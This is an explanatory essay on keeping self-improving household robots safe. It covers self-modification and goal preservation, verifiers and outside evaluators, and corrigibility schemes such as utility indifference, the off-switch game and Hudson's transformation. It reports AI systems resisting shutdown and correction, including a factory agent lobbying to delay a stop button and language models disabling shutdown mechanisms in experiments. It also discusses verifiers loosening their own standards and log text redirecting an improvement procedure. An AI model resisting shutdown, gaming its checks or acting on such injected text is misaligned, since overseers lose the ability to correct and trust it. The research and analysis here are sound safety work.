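Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent, like the realistic robot, anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent would not rewrite its utility function, but that agent modified itself only for a strict gain. In Everitt and colleagues' proof, a realistic agent can break ties in any way, and its modifications are still harmless by its original utility function.

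The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent starts with a policy that is optimal under the realistic formula.
- It knows exactly what each modification would do.
- Its utility function and its predictions about the world don't depend on which modifications it has made.

The theorem also covers only changes the agent makes to itself, not what it does to its inputs. If the cleaning robot's score depended on its camera image, even a realistic robot might hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens. Omohundro proposes defining the goal by what happens in the world, such as chess games actually won, instead of by an internal counter. But the robot then has to judge what happened using its world model, which may be wrong.

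The second assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. Fifty rounds of retraining might gradually move the drinks robot's route closer to people's chairs. Even a robot that judged every update by its original goal would accept each one if it couldn't predict the small change in route.

### When the goal is wrong

A realistic robot protects its goal from harmful changes, but it also protects any mistakes its designers made in specifying it. Suppose they defined a clean room as one with nothing on the floor, and the robot learns to throw away the children's toys. If the parents ask the engineers to make it leave the toys alone, the robot will protect its original goal from that change.

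The robot predicts that, after this correction, the floor would be bare on only half of all steps. Under its present utility function, accepting would reduce its total from 1 to 0.5, so it has a reason to refuse. It turned down idleness by the same calculation. Everitt and colleagues state that such an agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix a wrongly specified goal, and making it accept correction requires further design work.

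Learning can suffer in the same way. If designers plan for the utility function to change as the robot discovers what people want, a realistic robot would prefer to stop learning and keep its original function. It might also stop exploring. A drinks robot that tries an unfamiliar route on one trip in ten will usually expect those trips to go slightly worse, so it might reduce the rate to zero if it could edit that setting. Designers therefore cannot assume that a realistic agent will remain teachable.

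### Proving that a successor is safe

A person or program still has to check whether a proposed new version is better than the old one. The most demanding method is to require a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design from 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Schmidhuber writes that it can even replace its utility function if it first proves that the replacement is "useful according to the present utility function" (quoted in *Model-based Utility Functions*), so it would reject a change that made it idle.

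Proof runs into a difficulty when the new version will make proofs of its own. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses the term *tiling* for an agent that creates successors with goals like its own, and asks how it could trust them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff derived what they called the *Löbian obstacle* from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. For the drinks robot, the argument goes like this:

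1. The robot uses a proof system $T$ and takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe.
2. Its proposed successor would also use $T$ but would be better at finding proofs, so the robot can't predict everything the successor would do.
3. To approve the successor, the robot therefore wants to prove a general claim in $T$, that whenever $T$ proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
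4. Löb's theorem states that, for any statement $\varphi$, if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", then $T$ already proves $\varphi$.
5. If $T$ proved the general claim, it would therefore prove every action safe, including pouring boiling tea over the baby.

In symbols, where $\Box_T \varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$,

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box_T \varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

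So a useful proof system cannot certify its own conclusions in this general way. The robot could still approve a successor with a weaker proof system, because $T$ may be able to show that the weaker one is reliable. But that successor could approve only an even weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the last.

Designers can avoid the regress with a fixed proof checker outside the robot. Every successor would have to submit its proofs to the same checker, so people would vouch for the checker's reliability and no version of the robot would need to prove it. But the robot could never adopt a better proof system by itself.

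Even without this obstacle, a household robot could rarely prove that a change would help, because the proof would need accurate premises about floors, brakes and people. Fulton and Platzer's proofs guarantee a robot's safety only if one of its candidate models is accurate. Zhou and colleagues add that this method supports particular kinds of update to models and controllers, not arbitrary changes to the improvement procedure.

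### Testing successors instead

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, test a program's changes to itself instead of requiring proof that they help. They argue that such proof is impossible in practice for most changes, even in software. For instance, a new tool that seems certain to help a program write code might confuse the language model that has to use it.

Their system is software and has no body. It starts with one coding agent, which has a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and agents with few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit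 code.

After 80 rounds, the best agents could view and replace individual lines instead of whole files. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a language model choose the best. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that the initial agent and the best evolved agent solved in each of two sets.

| Benchmark | Evolved on | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
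| SWE-bench, selected problems | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, the 50 problems used in the search | Polyglot | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, full set | Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The gains partly carried over to a benchmark that the agent had not evolved on, so the system had learned more than the quirks of one test. The system also did better than a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. That version improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

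But the Polyglot results show that scores on the problems used to select an agent can overstate its ability. The evolved agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 problems used in the search and 30.7 per cent of the full set. Some of that difference may be chance, but a search that keeps high scorers will tend to favour agents that happened to do well on the problems it used.

The search also assumed that an agent that writes better code will be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a higher-scoring agent may have less promising descendants than a lower-scoring one. Their alternative guides the search with a measure of an agent's whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

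Neither benchmark measured safety, which is a more serious limit. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, which they kept in isolated environments with strict time limits. But they warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people want, such as safety, self-improvement could make the system worse in that respect over successive generations. For example, if robots were selected only on how many drinks they deliver, later versions could keep less distance from people.

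The method would also be harder to use on a physical robot. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and the system found the best agent only because it had kept those ancestors. A failed coding agent wastes computer time, but a bad version of the drinks robot might scald someone while the system was finding out whether that version's descendants were any good. Most of the search would therefore have to be done in simulation.

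### What a robot can change about itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it maintained its archive or chose which agents to modify. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), other software systems, such as Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that modifies them. Zhou and colleagues apply this distinction to robots. They divide a self-improving robot into the parts it uses to perform tasks and the improvement procedure, $\Phi$, which has three stages:

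- *Adapt* changes the parts of the robot outside its learned models, such as its notes, skills and controller code.
- *Train* selects experience and uses it to change the models' weights.
- *Verify* applies the acceptance tests and decides which changes to keep.

If $M_k$ stands for the whole task-performing system in generation $k$, including its learned weights, and $D_{k+1}$ for the robot's accumulated experience, the next generation is

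$$(M_{k+1}, \Phi_{k+1}) = \Phi_k(M_k, \Phi_k, D_{k+1})$$

The improvement procedure appears inside its own brackets because it can change itself. If the drinks robot learns a better way to hold a mug, that changes $M$. If it decides to start learning from failed deliveries as well as successful ones, that changes $\Phi$. Running the same training program on new data doesn't change $\Phi$.

Zhou and colleagues use this distinction to define six levels of self-improvement.

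| Level | What the robot lastingly changes by itself | Where its performance improves |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, or only with people's help | Not applicable |
| L1 | How it performs tasks | The same task |
| L2 | How it performs tasks and how it improves | The same task |
| L3 | How it performs tasks | Other tasks |
| L4 | How it performs tasks and how it improves | Other tasks |
| L5 | As L4 | Other tasks, with each new procedure producing a better robot than the previous one would have |

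A task counts as different if it needs a new skill or a new order of skills. Fetching a mug from a higher shelf is still the same task, but having to open a closed cupboard first makes it a different one. A level reflects how independently a robot improves and how widely its improvements apply, not how skilful it is. The phone-packaging fleet and Amin and colleagues' espresso-making robot would both be at L0, because people labelled the robots' attempts.

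For L5, researchers also have to distinguish gains from a better improvement procedure from gains due to extra practice. They would give the old and new procedures identical robots, experience and budgets, and compare the resulting robots. Each time the robot revises its procedure, the new version has to produce the better robot, and the gains must depend on changes based on what happened when the robot acted, in the real world or a physics simulator.

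As of October 2026, Zhou and colleagues find that no system in the literature they survey demonstrates recursive self-improvement in robots as they define it. Some existing systems have parts of what it requires. ASPIRE built a library of guidance from short simulated tasks and used it on longer ones, but the robot uses the library to perform tasks, so the library isn't part of the improvement procedure. In ENPIRE, robot results guide changes to the training code, but the pin-insertion experiment that the survey examines trained and tested the robot on the same task.

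This finding partly reflects a demanding definition and the lack of a suitable benchmark, so it doesn't show that such robots are far off. Evidence is also slow to collect in physical trials because robots take time to reset, their sensors miss things, and a failed attempt can cause permanent damage.

### Why a changeable verifier needs an outside judge

The verify stage can test changes to the other two stages by trying them out and examining the results, but it cannot test changes to itself this way because it could learn to meet its own standard without improving.

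Suppose the drinks robot's verifier rejects any policy that brings the robot within 30 cm of a person on more than one of 1,000 simulated trips. The improvement procedure proposes reducing the distance to 10 cm. More updates then pass, deliveries get faster, and every accepted policy counts as safe by the new standard. If the verifier treated more passes or faster deliveries as evidence for changing its standard, it would approve the change.

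Zhou and colleagues therefore require an independent evaluator, made up of tasks and a scoring standard that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or alter. It tests a verifier by testing the robots that the verifier approves. In the example, two copies of the robot would start from the same version, and a different verifier would select each copy's updates. Both copies would then be tested on the evaluator's own trips, still using the 30 cm standard. If the copy with the old, stricter verifier came too close once in 1,000 trips and the copy with the new verifier did so 40 times, the new verifier would fail the evaluation. Zhou and colleagues also want people to set the safety criteria before the comparison begins.

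Even with secrecy, the evaluator can become unreliable if the robot learns its score after every attempt, because the robot can select versions that happened to do well. Suppose 100 versions would each fail 5 per cent of tasks in the long run, and the evaluator tests each on 200 tasks. They will fail 10 on average, but the luckiest will usually fail no more than four, and so appear to succeed at least 98 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues recommend fresh final tests or a statistical correction, and limits on how much of its results the evaluator reveals.

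People also have to add tasks to the evaluator as the robot's work changes. Scores from before and after an addition aren't comparable, so people must either retest older versions or keep a fixed group of tasks for comparison. Even with a good score, the robot needs separate approval to work near people, which Zhou and colleagues base on evidence about the complete robot in the conditions where it will operate.

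### What has to stay out of reach

The no-collision rule can persist only if the improvement procedure cannot change the rule or the outside evaluator, or disable the mechanisms that stop the robot. Zhou and colleagues protect all of these. They also warn that text in a log could redirect a procedure that reads logs and edits code, and that such text must not give the procedure permission to change the protected components. The permissions therefore need protection too, as do the records the evaluator relies on. If the robot could delete every record of someone pulling it away from the armchair, its policy would look safe.

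A robot with arms may be able to physically bypass its software permissions. Everitt and colleagues imagine a humanoid that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code. The evaluator and the master copy of the rule would therefore be safer on a machine that the robot cannot touch or log in to. The filter that enforces the rule, however, has to stay on board, in memory that the robot cannot write to.

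Omohundro doubts that barriers can hold a sufficiently intelligent system, which would treat them as problems to solve. If designers made it averse to editing its own code, for example, it might build another agent to do the forbidden work. Everitt and colleagues likewise consider it more robust to build an agent that doesn't want to modify itself harmfully. But the agent that meets their conditions also defends its designers' mistakes, so neither barriers nor motives are sufficient. Barriers are a reasonable choice for present robots, which don't plan around them, but relying on them alone would be risky for a robot that could.

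Robots stay more adaptable if designers limit what they protect from modification. Freezing a whole improvement procedure can greatly reduce a system's progress, as Hyperagents improved much less when the part that does the rewriting stayed fixed. But the full version made its gains without being able to alter the tests used to score it. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a similar arrangement for the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an unmodifiable part could evaluate the rest and halt it.

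Designers can also protect a requirement while letting the robot improve how it meets it. After a technician replaces its brakes, the drinks robot might propose a new braking figure for its safety filter, and the outside evaluator could check that figure against the same minimum distance from people. The robot could not shorten the distance itself, even if it correctly judged it too cautious. Someone else would have to make that change, just as the parents would have to lift an old ban on entering the nursery.

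A robot needs more testing as it takes on new kinds of work. Zhou and colleagues note that repeating every test after every update could require more physical trials than developers can run, and that the trials can cause harm. They suggest retesting only the safety claims that a change calls into question. That works when the robot updates a braking figure, but not when a change introduces a hazard that no existing test covers. If the drinks robot taught itself to iron, it would have to leave the iron switched off until someone had written tests for using it near a child.

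## Whether a robot will let itself be stopped and corrected

The cleaning robot that threw away toys had a reason to refuse correction, because its present goal gave the corrected version a lower score. The parents need a robot that lets them change it anyway. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term for this property and set out four requirements. A corrigible system must:

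- tolerate, and preferably help, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures such as a stop button if they break, or at least report the fault
- preserve people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The drinks robot could meet some of these requirements and fail others. It might stop whenever someone presses its stop button but not report that the button's wire is coming loose. Or it might obey every order while hiding near misses that would have made someone press the button.

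Soares and colleagues point out that engineers can easily make a simple machine shut down at the press of a button. This becomes difficult when a system can evaluate options such as disabling the shutdown code or talking people out of pressing the button. A policy that copies past deliveries doesn't evaluate these options, but a language model that plans a robot's actions might, even if it has no lasting goals of its own.

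### Why a shutdown clause fails

Soares and colleagues turn the requirements into five criteria for a robot with a stop button. The robot must shut down when someone presses the button. It must have no incentive to prevent a press and no incentive to cause one. Any system it builds or turns into must also obey the button. When the button has not been pressed, the robot should do its normal work.

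Suppose designers add a clause about shutdown to the drinks robot's goal. Finishing the evening's deliveries is worth 10, shutting down after someone presses the shutdown button is worth 1, and there is an even chance that someone will press it. The robot can make sure that nobody presses the button, or that somebody does, but doing either subtracts 1 from the total. The table gives the expected value of each choice, with the best in bold.

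| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | **9** | 0 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | **19** |

If shutdown is worth 1, the robot does best by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If it is worth 20, the robot has a reason to cause a press. This can be dangerous too, because a robot that cannot reach its own button might do something alarming to make a person press it. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise whenever the value of shutdown is far enough from the value of continuing. The robot has a reason to interfere unless the two values match.

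*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows the same pattern in a simulated software agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, after which it loses 2 for each one. It earns 1 for each electric car both before and after the press. The agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press, and whenever it had any lobbying power, it used it to delay the press. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2, the agent stopped lobbying. When he raised it to 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

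### What indifference leaves out

Designers cannot set the matching value once and leave it, because the value of continuing changes. If guests arrive and the evening's deliveries become worth 30, a robot that gets 10 for shutting down has a reason to resist again. *Utility indifference*, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the balance as the robot works. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the robot's utility is

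$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

where $U_N$ scores normal work, $U_S$ scores shutting down properly, and $f(a)$ is compensation that depends on the robot's earlier action $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

If continuing is worth 10 and shutdown 1, the compensation is 9. The robot expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button, so it will not spend effort preventing or causing a press. After a press, it still shuts down, because the compensation is then fixed and shutting down properly gives the highest score.

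But the robot also has no motive to keep the button working. Suppose it notices the loose wire, and the effort of repairing it would lower the robot's score by 0.1. The robot expects 9.9 if it repairs the wire and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the wire alone. Likewise, if it programs a serving trolley to help with deliveries, it won't make the same small effort to ensure that the trolley obeys the button. Even if designers scored a trolley that ignores a press at −1,000, the compensation would rise to 1,010 and cancel the penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that such a robot won't give up any expected score, however little, to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

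Indifference can also give the robot a reason to press the button. The robot evaluates each action by considering only the evenings on which nobody presses it. Suppose an evening is worth 10 if the grandmother is awake and 0 if she is asleep, with equal chances. If the robot leaves the button alone, it expects a value of 5. If it rigs the button to go down whenever she is asleep, she is awake on every evening without a press, so it expects 10. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news".

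Holtman aims to close the first of these gaps and avoid certain manipulation incentives. He adds a safety layer to an agent's reward function, which gives the agent an incentive to protect the key parts of that layer. He proves that the agent meets all five criteria in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, where no forces are strong enough to break the safety features. His simulated agent predicts the future perfectly, but a home robot may not know that the floor is wet. Holtman also notes that later work found a case where an agent meets all the criteria but is still less corrigible than people would like.

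### The off-switch game

A robot may have a better reason to accept being stopped if it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can switch itself off, tell her its plan and wait for her decision, or act without giving her a chance to stop it.

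Suppose the drinks robot is about to take tea into the grandmother's bedroom. It estimates a probability of 0.6 that she wants the tea, which makes the action worth +10, and 0.4 that it would startle her awake, which makes it worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. The other choices are worth

$$\text{acting} = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

$$\text{waiting for a faultless person} = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

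Waiting is worth more because a faultless person stops the robot only when the action would do harm. If she instead makes the wrong decision 40 per cent of the time, she lets a good action through with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4:

$$\text{waiting for a fallible person} = 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

Her advice is now so unreliable that the robot does equally well without it. The robot's own confidence matters as much as her reliability.

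| Probability that the action is good | Act | Wait, faultless person | Wait, person errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

In general, if the robot believes an action is good with probability $p \geq 1/2$, and the person errs at rate $e$, waiting is worth $10(1 - p - e)$ more than acting. The robot therefore has a reason to wait only if the person errs less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 99 per cent sure defers only to someone who errs less than once in 100 decisions. A completely certain robot expects to gain nothing from even a faultless person, and to do better by bypassing anyone who ever makes a mistake. If its certainty comes from a faulty world model, it will ignore people just when they could have corrected it.

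Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and $\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}]$ measures how much more readily she permits better actions. If her decisions had nothing to do with an action's value, the first term would be zero and the robot would have no reason to let her stop it.

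Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. For example, a drinks robot that asked for approval at every step would take so long that the tea would usually be cold. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the required balance as a fine one.

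The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn. If it could check the bedroom camera to see whether the grandmother was asleep, it might disable the switch, look, and decide for itself. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that the result may not hold when the participants have only partial information, and that it assumes a robot already trying to maximise the person's utility. Giving a robot that aim is itself a difficult problem.

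### Interruptions during learning

In the off-switch game, the robot learns something from being stopped. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had nearly the opposite aim in their work on safely interruptible agents, also from 2016. They wanted to keep interruptions from changing what the robot learns to do.

Suppose an uninterrupted delivery past the armchair is worth 10 and one past the dining table is worth 8. The grandson is often vacuuming near the armchair and stops the robot on half of its trips there, which makes those trips worth 0. A robot that averages the actual results values the armchair route at 5, so it learns to avoid the place where someone stops it and switches to the table route.

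An *off-policy* learning method can avoid this because it estimates the value of the best available actions, even when the robot did something else. From its uninterrupted trips, the robot learns that continuing past the armchair is worth 10. It does not treat a forced halt as a result of choosing that route, so it keeps using the route and stops whenever the grandson tells it to. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong show that such methods can learn the best policy for the given reward as if nobody had interfered, provided that interruptions stay within certain limits on frequency.

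This protects the stop button from the learning process, but it means that stopping the robot doesn't correct it. If the grandson pressed the button because the robot was rushing at the armchair, the robot will rush at it again unless someone changes its reward or policy. Hudson also objects that the approach works only when the robot's description of the world excludes the robot itself and the shutdown signals. A robot that can see the button and predict a press doesn't meet that condition.

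### Whether people know when to stop it

Even a perfectly obedient robot can do harm if nobody realises it needs stopping. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt address this with *shutdown instructability*. In Hudson's summary, this requires the robot to shut down on request, keep a person informed enough to request shutdown whenever that would be beneficial, and make sure it can shut down without causing harm.

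If all three conditions hold, the person should end up no worse off than if the robot had been off, because whenever continuing would be worse, she asks it to stop and it stops safely. The requirement concerns the robot's behaviour, whatever its motives. It is demanding because the drinks robot would have to reveal that the mug is about to tip while there is still time to act, and then be able to put the mug down.

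### A robot with no preference about how long it runs

As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley proposes removing a robot's motive to resist shutdown by giving it incomplete preferences. The robot has preferences only between possible futures of the same length. It prefers making two deliveries in five minutes to making one in the same time. But it has no preference between making one delivery in two minutes and making two in five, so it has no reason to prevent a shutdown that would end its work early.

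A missing preference is different from indifference. If the robot were indifferent between those two futures, adding a third delivery to the longer one would make that future preferable, and the robot would again have a reason to resist. If it instead has no preference, the extra delivery doesn't create one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the proposal also doesn't require the robot to be uncertain about its goal, unlike the off-switch game.

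Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained software agents to behave this way in *gridworlds*, simple simulated worlds made of squares. The agents collected coins and could use a button to prolong a run. The researchers scored them on two measures. Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to bring about each available length $l$:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l) \log_2 \Pr(l)$$

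Usefulness measures how many coins an agent collects relative to the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent can be perfectly useful by this definition and still collect far less than it could. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 10. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects every coin available, so it gets a perfect usefulness score. But it averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent that always prolongs the run gets 10. The loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

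This drawback could matter in a home. Recharging lets a drinks robot run for longer, so a neutral robot might have no preference for plugging itself in before the guests arrive. Designers could require it to recharge, but then they would have to decide which ways of prolonging its work are acceptable. Hudson also worries that a robot that ignores its influence on how long it runs may let very unlikely events dominate its choices. That could make it perform badly or even resist correction.

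### Making refusal free

Hudson's own proposal begins with a surprising step: it gives the robot a way to refuse any correction at no cost. The robot then has no reason to spend effort on hiding its mistakes or disabling its switch. Next, designers score each action by what it would be worth if the robot refused correction, and add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

$$R_C(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } i = \text{accept} \\ 0 & \text{if } i = \text{refuse} \end{cases}$$

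Here $Q$ is the long-term value of action $a$ in situation $s$ under the original goal, and $i$ is the robot's decision about corrections. The robot maximises this new reward one step at a time, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later. It still chooses actions with good long-term results because $Q$ measures long-term value.

Suppose a delivery is worth 10, disabling the switch costs 1, and a person is going to stop the delivery if she can. With $\delta = 0.5$, the scores are:

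| Robot's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver and refuse to stop | **10** | 10 |
| Disable the switch and refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch but agree to stop if asked | 9 | 9.5 |
| Deliver and agree to stop if asked | 0 | **10.5** |

The transformed goal makes the robot start the same delivery but stop when the person asks. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't value avoiding correction for its own sake. If the robot's surroundings respond the same way whichever goal it has, the robot also performs as well as before until someone sends a correction. An extension of the method covers agents that the robot creates, but only if designers can identify the actions that create them.

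Hudson tested the method on software agents in two gridworlds. In one, an agent had to cross squares that might send a shutdown signal through either a proper or an improper channel. The agent could disable either kind of signal but was meant to disable only the improper ones. Agents with the transformed goal did this at a high rate, while agents trained by other methods almost never did. One of those methods rewarded agents for accepting updates. Another programmed them always to accept updates, but an agent that cannot refuse a correction still has a reason to stop the signal from reaching it.

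In the other gridworld, agents earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a correction that made them pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agents stayed closest to the intended behaviour. A large reward for accepting updates also worked well, although it often led agents to ignore ripe fruit beside them and seek out the supervised fruit in order to be corrected.

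The proof leaves one gap that matters for a physical robot, because the transformed goal would not discourage the robot from blocking a stop signal if it lost nothing by doing so. Engineers must therefore ensure that the robot loses something by blocking the signal. They must also rely on training to instil the transformed goal correctly, because the method deliberately gives the robot the means to refuse. Hudson describes the experiments as preliminary and has not shown that the method works on large language models.

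### Whether trained systems would resist by default

All these proposals try to prevent a motive that a trained robot might not have. Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

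Thorstad replies that a request to stop changes the situation. His dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a shout of "Stop!" gives the drinks robot evidence that something is wrong, and a robot that values people's wishes would not be indifferent to tampering after they have asked it to stop. This reply works only if the robot values those wishes or at least treats the shout as evidence.

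Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár offer a different argument that shutdown is unlikely in situations that training didn't cover. They assume that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. For each such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct several others that favour continuing. Thorstad rejects the assumption because modern models generalise from experience. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either, even if it has never encountered one.

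Thorstad disputes the claim that people could not shut down an AI system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. A household robot could hurt someone by resisting shutdown just once.

### Tests of shutdown resistance

The most direct evidence comes from Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, in which a language model controlled a physical robot dog and had to patrol a room. Pressing a large red button in the room would shut the robot down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulation.

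Ten trials show that a physical robot can do this, but they are too few to establish how often it would. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the physical robot's true rate is about 7 to 65 per cent.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Palisade had previously given software agents a series of maths problems to solve. Partway through, the agents learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment by the company's interpretability team, with 1,000 trials of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each condition. The team counted a trial as compliant only if the model went straight to the step that would shut it down.

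| Condition | Compliant trials (%) |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7 |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84 |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over the task | 100 |
| Also told that a newer model would replace it | 100 |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100 |

The team concluded that the model was trying to finish its work and could not tell which instruction mattered more. If it had placed a high value on its own survival, the threat of replacement should have made it resist. With the clearer instructions, two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 trials. The team does not claim that this wording would work everywhere or rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

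A commenter on the post argued that clear instructions may only outweigh a model's reasoning for resisting shutdown, not remove it. On this view, a model resists because it has worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off, and the same reasoning would apply to many other goals. Someone replied that avoiding a shutdown that blocks the current task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that there was no evidence here of the general tendency.

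*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were consistently less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give a model. Designers would normally put a robot constitution in the system prompt.

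The two sets of results are closer than they first appear. Thorstad notes that in Schlatter and colleagues' tests, an instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2 per cent. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, so its perfect results don't show that clear wording is enough for every model.

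Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the resistance to being stopped, but that resistance can still do harm. A family asking a robot for tea will not add that stopping when told matters more than delivering it. A robot that keeps going because its instructions were unclear can scald someone as badly as one that does so to preserve itself.

### Telling a real stop request from a false one

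A system may also resist because it doubts that a request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested this in October 2026 with seven current models working as software agents. They ran 63,000 tests, inserting stop requests into recordings of programming work. The models could ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the authorised operator.

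With this check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of tests on average, depending on the set of tasks. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the highest failure rate. Its last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a false stop request in a file or other data that the model read, so stopping was a mistake.

| Model | Did not comply, with check (%) | Did not comply, no check (%) | Obeyed a false request, no check (of 32) |
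|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Without a check, the models that complied most readily with genuine requests also tended to obey false ones. The check reduced non-compliance in six of the seven models on these tasks. In tests based on real developers' conversations, however, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request. The reason stated in some models' responses was to finish or submit the work first.

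Designers of a home robot could avoid part of this trade-off by letting anyone stop it and requiring proof of authority only for requests to change its goals or relax its limits. If a child tells a robot moving at one metre per second to stop, it may hit her before it finishes verifying her identity.

### Can corrigibility repair itself?

Designers would not need to make a robot perfectly corrigible at the start if small flaws in its corrigibility tended to disappear. *The Veto Variable* describes a version of this idea from the researcher Paul Christiano. Training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility a *stable attractor*, a condition that nearby systems tend to move towards. A mostly corrigible robot would help people find its faults, including faults in its corrigibility, and each repair would make the next one easier.

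Hudson gives a reason to expect some stability. Under the transformed goal, every action that accepts corrections earns a bonus, whatever the task, so training could instil this simple pattern early and preserve it while the rest of the goal changes. A corrigible system could even help identify improvements to its own goal without a conflict of interest.

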